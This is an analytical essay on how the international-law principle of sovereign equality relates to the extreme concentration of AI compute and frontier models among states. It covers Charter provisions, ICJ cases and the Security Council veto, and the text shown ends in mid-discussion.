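# Sovereign Equality in International Law and Extreme Inequality in AI Power

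## Legal equality and the AI gap between states

Sovereign equality is the principle that all states have the same legal standing, whatever their power. It is the first principle listed in the United Nations Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, and it also binds states as customary law. Tuvalu, with roughly ten thousand people, is the legal equal of the United States. It can make treaties, it has one vote in the UN General Assembly, and no other government has a legal right to give it orders. This legal equality has always existed alongside material inequality, the differences between states in wealth, arms, technology and other sources of power.

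Artificial intelligence has recently increased that inequality. Companies in the United States and China build almost all frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. About three-quarters of the world's compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models, is in the United States.

### The law between states

The usual legal test of statehood comes from the Montevideo Convention, a 1933 treaty between American states. It requires a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Size and wealth are not criteria, though recognition by other governments matters a good deal in practice. Taiwan arguably meets all four criteria, but most governments do not recognise it as a state and it has no seat at the UN. Yet it is home to TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford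 HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Sovereignty means supreme legal authority over a territory and its people, together with independence from any outside authority. In the 1928 Island of Palmas arbitration between the United States and the Netherlands, the Swiss jurist Max Huber equated sovereignty between states with independence. This independence is legal, so a state that relies on its neighbour for fuel and food is as sovereign as that neighbour. In everyday speech, sovereignty is a matter of degree, and a country loses some of it by buying its gas or software abroad. The term "sovereign AI", meaning compute and models at home, follows this everyday usage.

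States make international law chiefly through treaties and custom. A treaty is a written agreement between states, and as a rule it binds only those that join it. Rules of customary international law bind states because states generally follow them in the belief that the law requires it. Diplomats, for example, were immune from arrest under custom for centuries before a 1961 treaty put the rule in writing.

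No world police force enforces either kind of rule. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no officers to carry out its judgments. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can block such a decision. Most states comply with most rules anyway, partly because they want others to keep complying. When one state breaks a rule, the injured state can respond itself, for example by suspending an obligation it owes to the state that broke the rule. This favours states with more to withhold, so unequal power affects how rules work even when they are formally the same for every state.

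The United Nations "is based on the principle of the sovereign equality of all its Members" under Article 2(1) of its Charter. Article 2(4) prohibits members from threatening or using force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except when it takes enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

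None of the three provisions mentions technology or wealth. The second concerns force, and the third restrains only the organisation. Its members' duty to stay out of one another's affairs comes mainly from customary law. A state could acquire most of the world's AI capacity without breaching any of the three provisions.

### Who has the compute and the models

The most authoritative survey of the gap is the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026). The panel's scientists come from every region and serve in a personal capacity, so their findings are not the UN's official position. They estimate that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models, gives the same American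 and Chinese shares for May 2025. It adds that Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in high-performance computing, now play only marginal roles in AI clusters.

A newer estimate, reported on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page in October 2026, instead uses customs records to trace where AI chips end up. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for more than 190 other states. The two methods give different shares for China and for the remaining states, but nearly the same share for the United States.

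However, a data centre outside the United States may belong to an American company. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71% of the world's cumulative AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, less than any one of the top American cloud companies.

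The 5% excludes chips smuggled into China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total compute through 2025, though the range is very wide. Including them would raise China's share to only roughly 7 or 8%. Domestic production also seems unlikely to close the gap quickly, since Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American company Nvidia in 2026.

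The American lead is smaller when measured by counts of models. The United Nations panel credits institutions in the United States with 59 notable models in 2025, China with 35 and everyone else with 13. Stanford HAI counts 50 for the United States, 30 for China and 5 for South Korea, with one each for Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Stanford took its figures in February 2026 from a hand-curated database that keeps growing, which may explain the difference. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier" because a model can qualify through historical significance or heavy citation. A country with one notable model is therefore not necessarily near the leaders.

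The supply chain complicates this ranking, because the United States could not have built its lead without suppliers in much smaller places. The panel identifies three steps at which a single company has 80% or more of the world market: Nvidia in chip design, TSMC in leading-edge manufacturing, and the Dutch firm ASML in the lithography machines that this manufacturing requires. TSMC and ASML give their home governments some leverage, but not frontier models.

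### Open models and unequal use

States that cannot build a frontier model can still download a model that is nearly as good. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters a model learned in training, so anyone with enough hardware can run and adapt it. Developers of closed models keep the parameters and sell access. The gap between open and closed models is therefore a fair measure of how far behind a state without its own AI industry has to be.

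*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It takes an open model's score on an index that combines many tests and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points against 368 for the overall leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

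Earlier open releases had similar lags, including 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, so the gap does not seem to have closed or widened dramatically since 2024. Epoch AI, using its own index, found that the lag averaged four months from January to May 2026.

These figures probably understate the gap. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a government with early access to an unreleased system would have a longer lead than any public index shows. Running a downloaded model also takes compute, and most states have little of it. The two leading open-weight models come from China and the United States, so any other state that relies on them needs foreign companies to keep publishing.

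AI use follows yet another pattern. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) found that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South used AI in the first quarter of 2026, and that the gap was growing. The United Arab Emirates ranked first at 70.1%, while the United States ranked 21st at 31.3%. Countries do not need a national frontier laboratory to use AI heavily, and those that build the best models do not always do so. Where use is lowest, a more basic obstacle is lack of internet access. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told a conference in Shanghai in July that a third of humanity is still offline (Global Issues, 2026).

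The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) concludes from this separation between building and using AI that developing countries can benefit without building giant general-purpose models, if they adapt cheaper tools to local languages and needs and avoid dependence on a single supplier. The economic argument is persuasive, but the United Nations panel is concerned with the capacity to influence how AI develops. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and 118 countries take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. The panel warns that a country can get real value from foreign systems while losing practical control over their standards and safeguards.

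### Three kinds of AI power

"AI power" covers at least three different things, and the figures above bear on them unequally.

One is military and cyber capability. Governments keep most of their military systems secret, so outsiders can say more about hacking, where they can test the models themselves. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese firm Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models. This lag is longer than the general indices show, but it still leaves dangerous tools within reach of nearly everyone. In tests summarised on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. Poor states can now afford some offensive capability of this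 kind. Defence is harder for them. The panel finds the Global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse because it has fewer resources to withstand attacks and recover from them.

Countries also gain economic weight from owning the companies that earn money from AI and the machines they run on. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, a far wider gap than the one in model quality. The panel worries that if AI shifts production from labour to capital, and a few countries own the capital, states that rely on taxing wages will lose revenue through no fault of their own. Like older forms of wealth, economic weight from AI brings influence slowly, through investment, trade terms and aid.

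The third kind of power is control of services that others depend on. A hospital system, a tax office or an army may run on a model in a foreign data centre, under terms that a foreign company sets. The panel refers to the coercive power of withdrawing compute, and counts the producer's inability to revoke access as an advantage of open-weight models. This kind of power is the least visible of the three because nothing happens until someone uses that control. It also fits the Charter's categories worst, since switching off a subscription looks very little like the armed attacks that the drafters of Article 2(4) had in mind.

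However, a government does not automatically command the services its companies sell or the facilities on its soil. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) maps the positions that countries hold in the chain from raw materials to finished models. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland account for nine positions, while activity on Swiss territory accounts for one. Vietnam has the opposite profile, with one position through its own firms and four through foreign-owned work on its territory. A headquarters and a factory give a government different things to regulate, tax or threaten, and the report adds that neither amounts to control by itself. This also applies to the United States. According to the United Nations panel, private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025, and those companies make many of the decisions about who gets access to them.

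International law has long coexisted with large gaps in technology between states. Around 1900, British companies owned most of the world's submarine telegraph cables, and other governments relied on them to send messages. When the UN Charter came into force in October 1945, with sovereign equality as a founding principle, only one member had the atomic bomb, then the most destructive weapon ever made. No other member had one for almost four years. A lag of 93 days looks modest compared with that monopoly.

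But this comparison may understate the AI gap. A bomb built four years after a rival's still deters, whereas an AI model a few months behind may consistently lose to the better one in hacking or research. An atomic bomb could not do a country's accounting or design its medicines, while the same AI models and data centres now contribute to all three kinds of power at once. The panel also observes that access to frontier models is becoming more important for producing the next generation, which would make a lead self-reinforcing. The steady release of open models works against this, as does the leader's own dependence on chips from Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. So far the evidence shows an extreme concentration of AI capacity, but not decisive AI superiority, meaning a lead large enough for one state to secure its preferred outcomes against all others and keep that position. Is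 the AI gap like the inequalities that sovereign equality has always had to accommodate, or is it different in kind?

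## What sovereign equality guarantees

The UN Charter makes sovereign equality the basis of the organisation without defining it. Some lawyers have thought a definition unnecessary because a sovereign state is subordinate to no other, so all sovereign states are equal in that respect. The Italian jurist Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz dismissed the phrase as "too tautological for words". But having no superior does not settle whether a small state can take a large one to court, or whether a new rule needs the small state's agreement. Koskenniemi and Kari (2020), in *Sovereign Equality*, describe the phrase as a "fighting expression" for the newly independent states that pressed for a fuller definition in the 1960s.

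### The six elements

Those states got their definition in the Friendly Relations Declaration, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus on 24 October 1970 as Resolution 2625. The text, printed in the UN General Assembly's *Resolutions Adopted on the Reports of the Sixth Committee* (1970), gives all states equal rights and duties "notwithstanding differences of an economic, social, political or other nature". It then lists six elements of sovereign equality:

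- (a) States are juridically equal, so the same law applies to all of them.
- (b) Each state has the rights that come with full sovereignty, such as making its own laws and concluding treaties.
- (c) Each state must respect the personality of the others, which means treating them as legal persons with rights of their own.
- (d) A state's territorial integrity and political independence are inviolable.
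- (e) Each state may freely choose and develop its political, social, economic and cultural systems.
- (f) Each state must carry out its international obligations in good faith and live in peace with other states.

A General Assembly resolution of this kind does not bind states by itself, but in 1986 the International Court of Justice treated states' support for the Declaration as evidence of customary law, which is binding.

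The last element implies that a state that signs an onerous or one-sided treaty remains the equal of the state that gains from it. In 1923, Germany argued before the Permanent Court of International Justice that its sovereignty entitled it to close the Kiel Canal to a ship carrying arms to Poland. The court rejected this argument because the Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal to all nations at peace with Germany, and it regarded the power to make such commitments as an attribute of sovereignty.

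Most of the 1970 list came from the 1945 San Francisco conference, where governments drafted the Charter. A special committee agreed on the wording in 1964 by reusing a text from that conference. The only substantive addition was (e), which came from socialist and developing states. Koskenniemi and Kari recount that the developing states had wanted much more. Proposals that failed to win consensus included rights to dispose freely of national wealth and natural resources, to take part equally in international institutions, and to remove foreign military bases. Western governments were willing to restate legal equality, but the two sides could not agree on words that would give it economic content.

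The six elements therefore concern legal standing and independence. None of them entitles a state to a share of the world's resources or technology.

### From Vattel's dwarf to Kelsen's capacity

The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel gave the classic statement of sovereign equality in 1758, when he wrote that "a dwarf is as much a man as a giant" and that a small republic is no less sovereign than the most powerful kingdom. He argued by analogy. People are naturally equal, nations consist of people, and nations can be thought of as free persons living together without a common ruler, so nations must be equal too.

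The analogy between people and states is weaker than it looks. Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal in fact because even a weak person can kill a strong one in their sleep, but San Marino poses no such threat to France. Vattel's contemporaries in government were also slow to adopt his conclusion that states are equal. In 1793 the abbé Grégoire, a French revolutionary, proposed a declaration of the rights of nations in 21 articles, one of which abolished ranks among their representatives, but the National Convention never adopted the declaration. The German lawyer Georg Friedrich von Martens thought such declarations pointless because they would be unnecessary under the conditions that would make states obey them.

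By the early twentieth century, lawyers based sovereign equality on consent rather than nature. Oppenheim (1912), in the influential English-language textbook *International Law. A Treatise*, argued that international law exists because states agree that rules should govern their dealings. A state that joins this community keeps its freedom of action but accepts limits on it for the sake of the other members, who accept the same limits in return. Recognition by the existing members gives the new state international personality, which includes equality, so it joins, in Oppenheim's words, "as an equal to equals".

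Oppenheim drew three consequences from sovereign equality. When a question needs the consent of the community, each state has one vote. The weakest state's vote legally counts for as much as the strongest's, so a new treaty rule binds only the states that sign it, join it later or accept it tacitly through custom. And no state can claim jurisdiction over another. Exceptions included protectorates and the states that European lawyers did not regard as fully civilised.

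Oppenheim insisted that this legal equality was distinct from political equality, which did not exist. Eight great powers led the world in 1912, and smaller states went along with whatever they arranged. But a great power held its position through size and strength, and could lose it without any change in the law. Thomas Lawrence, an English contemporary, argued instead that when general consent makes the rules, a political arrangement that everyone accepts and acts on has become a legal one. Oppenheim replied that small states could follow the great powers as leaders without recognising them as legal superiors.

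Oppenheim's position seems stronger, because following someone's lead does not usually create a duty to keep following it. But the distinction depends on small states being able to refuse, at least sometimes. If they never could, their consent would be a formality, and it would be hard to say what their legal equality consisted of. Oppenheim was aware of this danger and thought international law needed a balance of power to survive.

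The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen narrowed the claim further in a 1944 *Yale Law Journal* article. He argued that equality means all states have the same capacity for rights and duties, though the rights they actually hold can differ. A coastal state has fishing grounds that a landlocked state lacks, yet neither is the other's superior. In his view, equality requires only that states in the same conditions have the same rights and duties.

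Kelsen saw that this formula is nearly empty, because a rule can set any condition. A rule that gives a privilege to "any state that is a great power" satisfies the formula, and so would one that reserved a right for any state able to train a frontier AI model. Equal capacity does rule out treating a state as unable to hold rights of its own, which was roughly the position of a colony. This guarantee mattered a great deal to the peoples who became independent after 1945, but it is much smaller than the word "equality" suggests.

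### Equality in court, in lawmaking and in existence

In *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004), the international lawyer Gerry Simpson divides sovereign equality into three parts. Formal equality is equality before the law, especially in court. Legislative equality means that each state has one vote in making law and that no rule binds a state without its consent. Existential equality is the equal right to exist, be independent and choose a political system. The division is useful because a state can have one kind and lack another.

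Nauru's case against Australia, which Simpson (2012) refers to in *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux*, illustrates formal equality well. Nauru is a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres, much of which was once covered in phosphate, a valuable fertiliser. Before independence in 1968, it was a UN trust territory under Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and Australia administered it for all three. Mining left bare limestone pinnacles across large parts of the island. In May 1989 Nauru, with about 9,000 people, asked the International Court of Justice to hold Australia, with about 17 million, responsible for restoring the land mined before July 1967.

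In *Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru* (1992), Australia objected to the International Court of Justice hearing Nauru's case against it. One objection was that three governments had held the trusteeship over Nauru but Nauru had sued only one, so the court could not judge Australia's conduct without also judging two absent states. The court rejected this objection by nine votes to four. It upheld only one objection, which concerned a separate claim to overseas assets. Australia settled the following year for 107 million Australian dollars, before the court had ruled on the merits.

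Nauru was not a member of the UN when it sued Australia at the International Court of Justice. It had joined the court's statute separately, and from then on its size made no difference to the procedure. But it could sue only because Australia had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance. Formal equality gives Nauru and Australia the same standing once they are in court, but it does not compel a state to accept the court's jurisdiction.

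Formal equality can work against a poorer state, because judges have declined to let wealth change how the law applies. When Tunisia and Libya asked the International Court of Justice how to divide the continental shelf between them, Tunisia argued that it was the poorer country and had less oil. In 1982 the court refused to take this into account, because a poor country might become rich tomorrow by discovering a valuable resource.

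Legislative equality is clearest when a state refuses to join a treaty that nearly every other state wants. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members keep nuclear weapons only if they exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Kelsen's formula permits this kind of conditional rule. India called the treaty discriminatory and stayed out, so its nuclear tests in 1974 and 1998 did not violate it. Supplier states still restricted nuclear exports to India after the 1974 test, and the United States imposed sanctions after the 1998 tests. A smaller country might not have been able to withstand these measures.

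Refusal is even harder under customary law, because a rule can bind a state that stayed silent while it was forming. A state needs a well-staffed foreign ministry to follow every emerging rule closely enough to object in time. The principle of one state, one vote also has exceptions. Votes at the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank depend on financial contributions, and five states have special rights in the UN Security Council.

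The leading case on existential equality is Nicaragua's case against the United States over American support for the Contra rebels. The US Congress had accused Nicaragua's Sandinista government of setting up a communist dictatorship. In its 1986 judgment, the International Court of Justice held that a state does not break customary law by following any particular doctrine, and that holding otherwise would make nonsense of state sovereignty. This is element (e) of the 1970 list applied to a small state with a much stronger and hostile neighbour.

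Existential equality was also the last of the three to become a firm legal guarantee. In Oppenheim's account of the law in 1912, a victorious state could lawfully annex a defeated one and end its existence, even though the two were legal equals. The Charter's ban on force and the Declaration's rule against recognising territorial gains made by force ended that right. "Sovereign equality" therefore guarantees more than it once did, and anyone who claims that great inequalities have always been compatible with it needs to specify which version they mean.

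### Why one state cannot judge another

The third consequence Oppenheim drew from equality, that no state has jurisdiction over another, survives as state immunity. Lawyers often state the principle in Latin as *par in parem non habet imperium* (an equal has no authority over an equal). If an Italian court could try Germany without Germany's consent, Italy would be acting as Germany's superior.

German forces deported Luigi Ferrini, an Italian, to forced labour in 1944. He later sued Germany in Italy, and in 2004 Italy's highest civil court allowed the claim. Italian courts also agreed to enforce Greek judgments against Germany for the massacre in the village of Distomo, where German troops killed more than 200 people in June 1944. Germany admitted the crimes but denied that Italian judges had any power to rule on them.

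In *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2012), the International Court of Justice found for Germany by twelve votes to three. It held that immunity "derives from the principle of sovereign equality" and covers the acts of a state's armed forces, however grave the crimes. A government can usually be sued abroad over commercial acts, such as failing to pay for a shipment of cement. The court described immunity as a procedural rule that determines who may hear a claim, not whether the conduct was lawful. In his *Separate Opinion*, Judge Bennouna added that immunity is not a means of evading international law and that Germany had to assume responsibility for what its organs had done.

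This distinction did little to help the claimants, who had no other court to go to. They were individuals, the weaker party in the case, and the equality of states blocked their claims. Two years later, Italy's Constitutional Court refused to apply the ruling within Italy because doing so would have left the victims without a court to hear their claims.

Immunity protects weak states from the courts of strong ones, but unevenly. In certain terrorism cases, American law removes immunity from governments that the United States has listed as sponsors of terrorism. Iran, which is on the list, responded with a similar law allowing suits against the United States. American judges have awarded billions of dollars against Iran and have been able to reach Iranian assets to pay some of it. Iranian courts have very few American assets to seize, so Iran's law has had much less effect.

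### States that exist mainly in law

A state can also be fully sovereign in law but have little capacity to govern. In *Quasi-states* (1990), the political scientist Robert Jackson applied the title's term to such countries. He distinguished negative sovereignty, the legal freedom from outside interference, from positive sovereignty, the practical ability to make policy and provide services. European states had mostly built up this practical ability before other states recognised their legal freedom, but many former colonies gained legal freedom with little ability to govern.

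Colonial governments had long maintained that their subjects were not ready for independence. In 1960 the General Assembly deliberately rejected this argument, declaring that inadequate preparation should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence. From then on, a people did not need to show that it could run a modern state before becoming independent.

Jackson and Carl Rosberg had already used the idea in a 1982 article to explain why weak African states survived. Several governments controlled only part of their territory. Their states would have been easy to conquer in early modern Europe, but international recognition kept them in existence. Somalia is a later and more extreme case. Its central government collapsed in 1991, but it remained a state and a UN member. Somaliland, in the north, built a working government, but for more than thirty years no UN member recognised it.

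Jackson worried that this legal protection shelters bad rulers, who can live on recognition and foreign aid without building institutions or answering to their citizens. The worry is reasonable, but a test of states' capacity to govern would revive the argument that colonial powers used, and somebody would have to administer it. Capacity also comes in degrees and changes with technology. Most countries would fail a test that required the expertise to assess frontier AI models, and nobody would conclude that they should lose their legal standing.

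### Does legal equality hide real inequality?

Sovereign equality may do harm by making it look acceptable for a state that is equal in law to be almost powerless in fact. Kingsbury, in *Sovereignty and Inequality* (1998), argues that sovereignty has let international lawyers avoid the subject of inequality. In his account, lawyers can treat obvious hierarchies, such as the Security Council, as anomalies because equality is the official starting point. Poverty becomes a domestic matter because each state is responsible for its own people, even though international institutions promote the markets that affect it. And an unfair rule looks legitimate once a government has consented to it.

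The last of these is probably the most serious. Legislative equality protects consent, and a poor state that accepts bad terms because it has no alternative has still consented. The more unequal the parties are, the less we can judge a bargain's fairness by their equal right to refuse it.

Parfitt (2013) goes further in *The Unequal Equality of Sovereigns*, contending that states are "unequally equal". The old European states based the criteria for statehood on themselves, and newer states had to meet those criteria or promise to. When a newer state falls short, on Parfitt's account, its equality does not prevent intervention and may even permit it, to hold the state to the conditions of its entry. Simpson's history of great-power privilege traces legal hierarchy to the superior strength of some states, whereas Parfitt argues that the law itself helps to create material inequality.

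Parfitt's claim has a good deal of support as history, but it seems too strong as a description of current law. The 1970 Declaration protects old and new states equally, and nothing in it permits intervention against a state that fails to meet expectations. Parfitt's better evidence comes from practice, since interventions in recent decades have targeted countries such as Haiti, Libya and Iraq, but never France.

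The opposite objection is that equality between states protects them too well. Janne Nijman raises it in The Broker's *Human inequality puts sovereign equality to the test*, quoting the American lawyer Michael Glennon's claim that treating states as equals prevents us from treating individuals as equals. If every government has the same right to be left alone, people under a murderous one cannot get the protection that people elsewhere enjoy. The Italian and Greek claimants against Germany faced a version of this problem.

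Kingsbury accepts much of the criticism and still defends sovereignty. He considers an alternative that would treat the state as one regulator among many and assign authority to whichever body could use it best. Strong states would lose little under such a system, but weak states would lose a barrier against coercion and the main place where their citizens can make political choices for themselves. In *Sovereign equality today* (Oxford University Press), Umut Özsu similarly grants that the principle has covered up injustice, but points out that it has often given weaker states some protection against aggression.

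Koskenniemi and Kari add a reason to prefer the crude rule that every state gets the same treatment. It leaves no one the discretion to grade states by need or merit. Domestic law can treat rich and poor citizens differently, for instance through taxation, because citizens share some idea of what they owe one another, but states share much less. Grading states would require a judge they all trusted, and would uncomfortably resemble the old ranking by civilisation.

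Weak states have good reason to value sovereign equality, since legal status is the one thing they hold equally with every other state. That status can also be worth money. Tuvalu has 26 square kilometres of land, but the law of the sea gives every coastal state rights over resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore, and Tuvalu's zone covers more than 700,000 square kilometres. Foreign fleets pay to fish there. Beijing and Taipei have both courted Nauru because its recognition counts as one state's recognition, and in January 2024 it switched from Taipei to Beijing. Neither country is powerful as a result, and governments that sell fishing licences or diplomatic support do so partly because they have little else to sell.

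Powerful states also complain about the principle, which suggests that it puts them at some disadvantage. Robert Klein's 1974 history of the idea records the grievance that an organisation's smallest members, who pay a fraction of its budget, can outvote those who pay the most. They can do so in the UN General Assembly, but most of its resolutions are recommendations. Where a vote commits serious money or military force, the states that would have to supply them have usually insisted on more influence than a single vote provides.

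## The veto and other legal privileges of great powers

Some great powers have obtained this extra influence as a legal right, under treaties that smaller states also signed. Simpson calls this legalised hegemony, and defines it as an arrangement in which minor powers recognise the superior status of "a powerful elite of states" as a political fact, from which "certain constitutional privileges, rights and duties" follow. Members of the elite treat one another roughly as equals. A state that gets its way by threatening its neighbours has no such privilege, because no rule obliges them to give in.

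Supporters of sovereign equality have often accepted such privileges. Pieter Kooijmans, a Dutch jurist who later sat on the International Court of Justice, published a long study of the principle in 1964. As Simpson reads him, he thought some inequalities had to take legal form because the legal order could not succeed without them. The amount of inequality that smaller states would agree to has varied considerably.

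### Vienna, The Hague and San Francisco

Simpson (2004) begins his history with the Congress of Vienna. Governments from across Europe sent delegates there in autumn 1814, after Napoleon's first defeat. Many delegates expected a general congress, but they never deliberated as one body. Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia, joined by France in January 1815, settled the main territorial questions among themselves. Prussia took part of Saxony, with about two-fifths of its people, and Genoa, which had hoped to be a republic again, went to the King of Sardinia. The smaller states could then accede to a finished text. The Congress did make one egalitarian reform, ranking ambassadors by their date of arrival instead of by their rulers' importance.

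Forty-four states attended the second Hague peace conference in 1907, and each had one vote. The United States, Germany and Britain wanted a permanent arbitration court with 17 judges. Eight great powers would always have a judge on it, and the other states would take turns, with longer turns for the larger ones. Ruy Barbosa, the Brazilian delegate, objected that states that had come as equals could not sign away their equality, and proposed that every state appoint a judge. The great powers thought a court with more than forty judges would be unworkable. The conference recommended the court but did not specify how to choose its judges, so it was never set up.

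In 1920, the League of Nations adopted a workable method of choosing judges for its new court. A judge needed a majority both in the Assembly, where every state had a vote, and in the Council, where the great powers had permanent seats. The United Nations elects judges to the International Court of Justice in much the same way. No state has a legal right to a judge there. Britain lost its judge in the 2017 election, and Russia lost its judge in 2023. Barbosa's resistance therefore had a lasting effect, at least on courts.

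It achieved much less for the Security Council, which decides on sanctions and force. *Living with the Veto* (2026), by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, traces the veto to the Yalta conference of February 1945. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States agreed there that permanent members of the new Council could block its decisions on matters of substance. When fifty governments met at San Francisco that spring, several objected that this violated sovereign equality, and some warned that a fixed list of permanent members would not keep up with changes in power. Australia tried to exempt the peaceful settlement of disputes from the veto and lost by 20 votes to 10. The sponsoring powers answered that they could not be expected to act on a decision they had not agreed to. Tom Connally, an American senator, tore up his copy of the draft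 after telling the delegates that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter.

### How the veto works

Article 23 of the Charter gives the Council fifteen members. The General Assembly elects ten for two-year terms, and the article names the other five as China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. (The text still has "the Republic of China" and "the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics", although the government in Beijing took over the first seat in 1971 and Russia the second in 1991.) The article sets no general condition of the kind Kelsen had in mind, which a rising state could one day meet, so India and Japan cannot qualify for one of the five seats.

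Under Article 27, each member of the Security Council has one vote. A procedural decision, such as adding an item to the agenda, needs any nine votes. Every other decision needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", which gives each permanent member a veto. Under a statement that the great powers issued at San Francisco, they can also veto the decision on whether a question is procedural. Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not when it votes on sanctions or force, and Council members have rarely insisted on abstention. The United States was thus able to veto a 1986 draft resolution calling for compliance with the Nicaragua judgment.

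A permanent member's abstention does not block a Security Council decision, although the phrase "concurring votes", read literally, would mean that it does. The Council has followed this practice since 1946, and the International Court of Justice accepted it in a 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia. A permanent member can therefore show displeasure without stopping a resolution, and sponsors often weaken a draft in the hope that a permanent member will abstain instead of vetoing it. A permanent member's vote against a draft counts as a veto only if the draft would otherwise have passed.

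Article 108 of the UN Charter protects this arrangement. An amendment to the Charter needs a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly's members, then ratification by two-thirds of all UN members, including every permanent member of the Security Council. Even if the other 192 members agreed that France should lose its veto, France could block the amendment by not ratifying it.

*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 320 vetoes up to 7 April 2026. Russia has cast at least two more since then and China at least one, which gives these totals at the end of October:

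| Permanent member | All vetoes | Excluding votes on UN membership | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia (and Soviet Union) | 158 | 107 | 44 |
| United States | 94 | 87 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| China | 23 | 21 | 20 |
| France | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Much of the Soviet lead comes from the early years, when Moscow vetoed UN membership for applicants it expected to side with the West. Permanent members have also used the veto to protect their friends. Security Council Report finds that the United States has cast most of its vetoes for Israel's benefit, while Russia has blocked 18 drafts on Syria since 2011. Between 1974 and 1981, Britain, France and the United States jointly vetoed ten drafts concerning South Africa and its occupation of Namibia. A weak state can thus enjoy some of a permanent member's privilege, but only if it has that member as a patron.

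The number of vetoes is a poor measure of how well the Council works. Permanent members vetoed only ten drafts in the 1990s, fewer than in any other decade, but the United States was so dominant in those years that other states either accepted its lead or were too weak to challenge it. From 2015 to 2024, permanent members vetoed 37 drafts. The count also leaves out drafts that sponsors abandoned because they expected a veto.

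### The debate rule of 2022

Because the five permanent members can block any change to Article 27, other states have tried to make the veto more embarrassing to use. In April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 76/262 by consensus. Liechtenstein, with about 40,000 people, led the effort. Whenever a permanent member casts a veto, the Assembly's president must convene a debate on the situation within ten working days, unless the Assembly is already holding an emergency special session on it. The state that cast the veto speaks first. It doesn't have to explain itself, but as of March 2026 every such state had chosen to speak. France, Britain and the United States co-sponsored the resolution. France and Britain gave up little by doing so, because neither has cast a veto since December 1989.

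The Assembly held its 21st debate of this kind on 16 April 2026, after Russia and China had vetoed a draft resolution on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. According to the transcript, *General Assembly* (United Nations, 2026), Russia's representative argued that the draft would have legitimised further attacks on Iran and that the veto had helped make a ceasefire possible. Kuwait, speaking for six Arab states, replied that the veto had sent the world the wrong message about threats to international waterways. The Assembly's president urged members to move from debate to action by proposing draft resolutions.

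A later case shows how little a General Assembly debate can do after a veto. On 30 October Russia vetoed an American draft that would have endorsed autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty for Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony that Morocco annexed in 1975. A Russian draft to extend the UN peacekeeping mission there then failed by three votes to one, with eleven abstentions (Lederer, 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*). The mission's mandate ran out the next day, after 35 years. When the Assembly debated the veto on 10 November, Latvia said its vote for the American text did not mean it recognised Moroccan sovereignty (García, 2026, *La Asamblea General de la ONU deja al descubierto las diferencias*). The Assembly took no new decision on the territory's status.

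The rule has made vetoes more public and gives nearly two hundred states a regular chance to respond, but there is little sign that it has made vetoes rarer. Vetoes blocked seven draft resolutions in the Council in 2024, the most since 1986. Voluntary pledges have done no better with the states that hold the veto. By March 2026, 130 UN members had signed a code of conduct promising not to vote against credible action to stop atrocities, but France and Britain were the only permanent members among them.

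### Does consent reconcile the veto with equality?

The usual legal defence of the veto is that every UN member agreed to it by ratifying the Charter. The Kiel Canal case, decided against Germany, held that a state exercises its sovereignty when it accepts a treaty obligation, so accepting a lesser vote in one body need not diminish its equality. Tuvalu still has the same legal standing as a permanent member in a treaty negotiation or before the International Court of Justice. Smaller states also gained from the Charter, above all from its ban on the use of force. And the Charter gave fewer states a veto than the League of Nations had, since any member of the League's Council could block most decisions.

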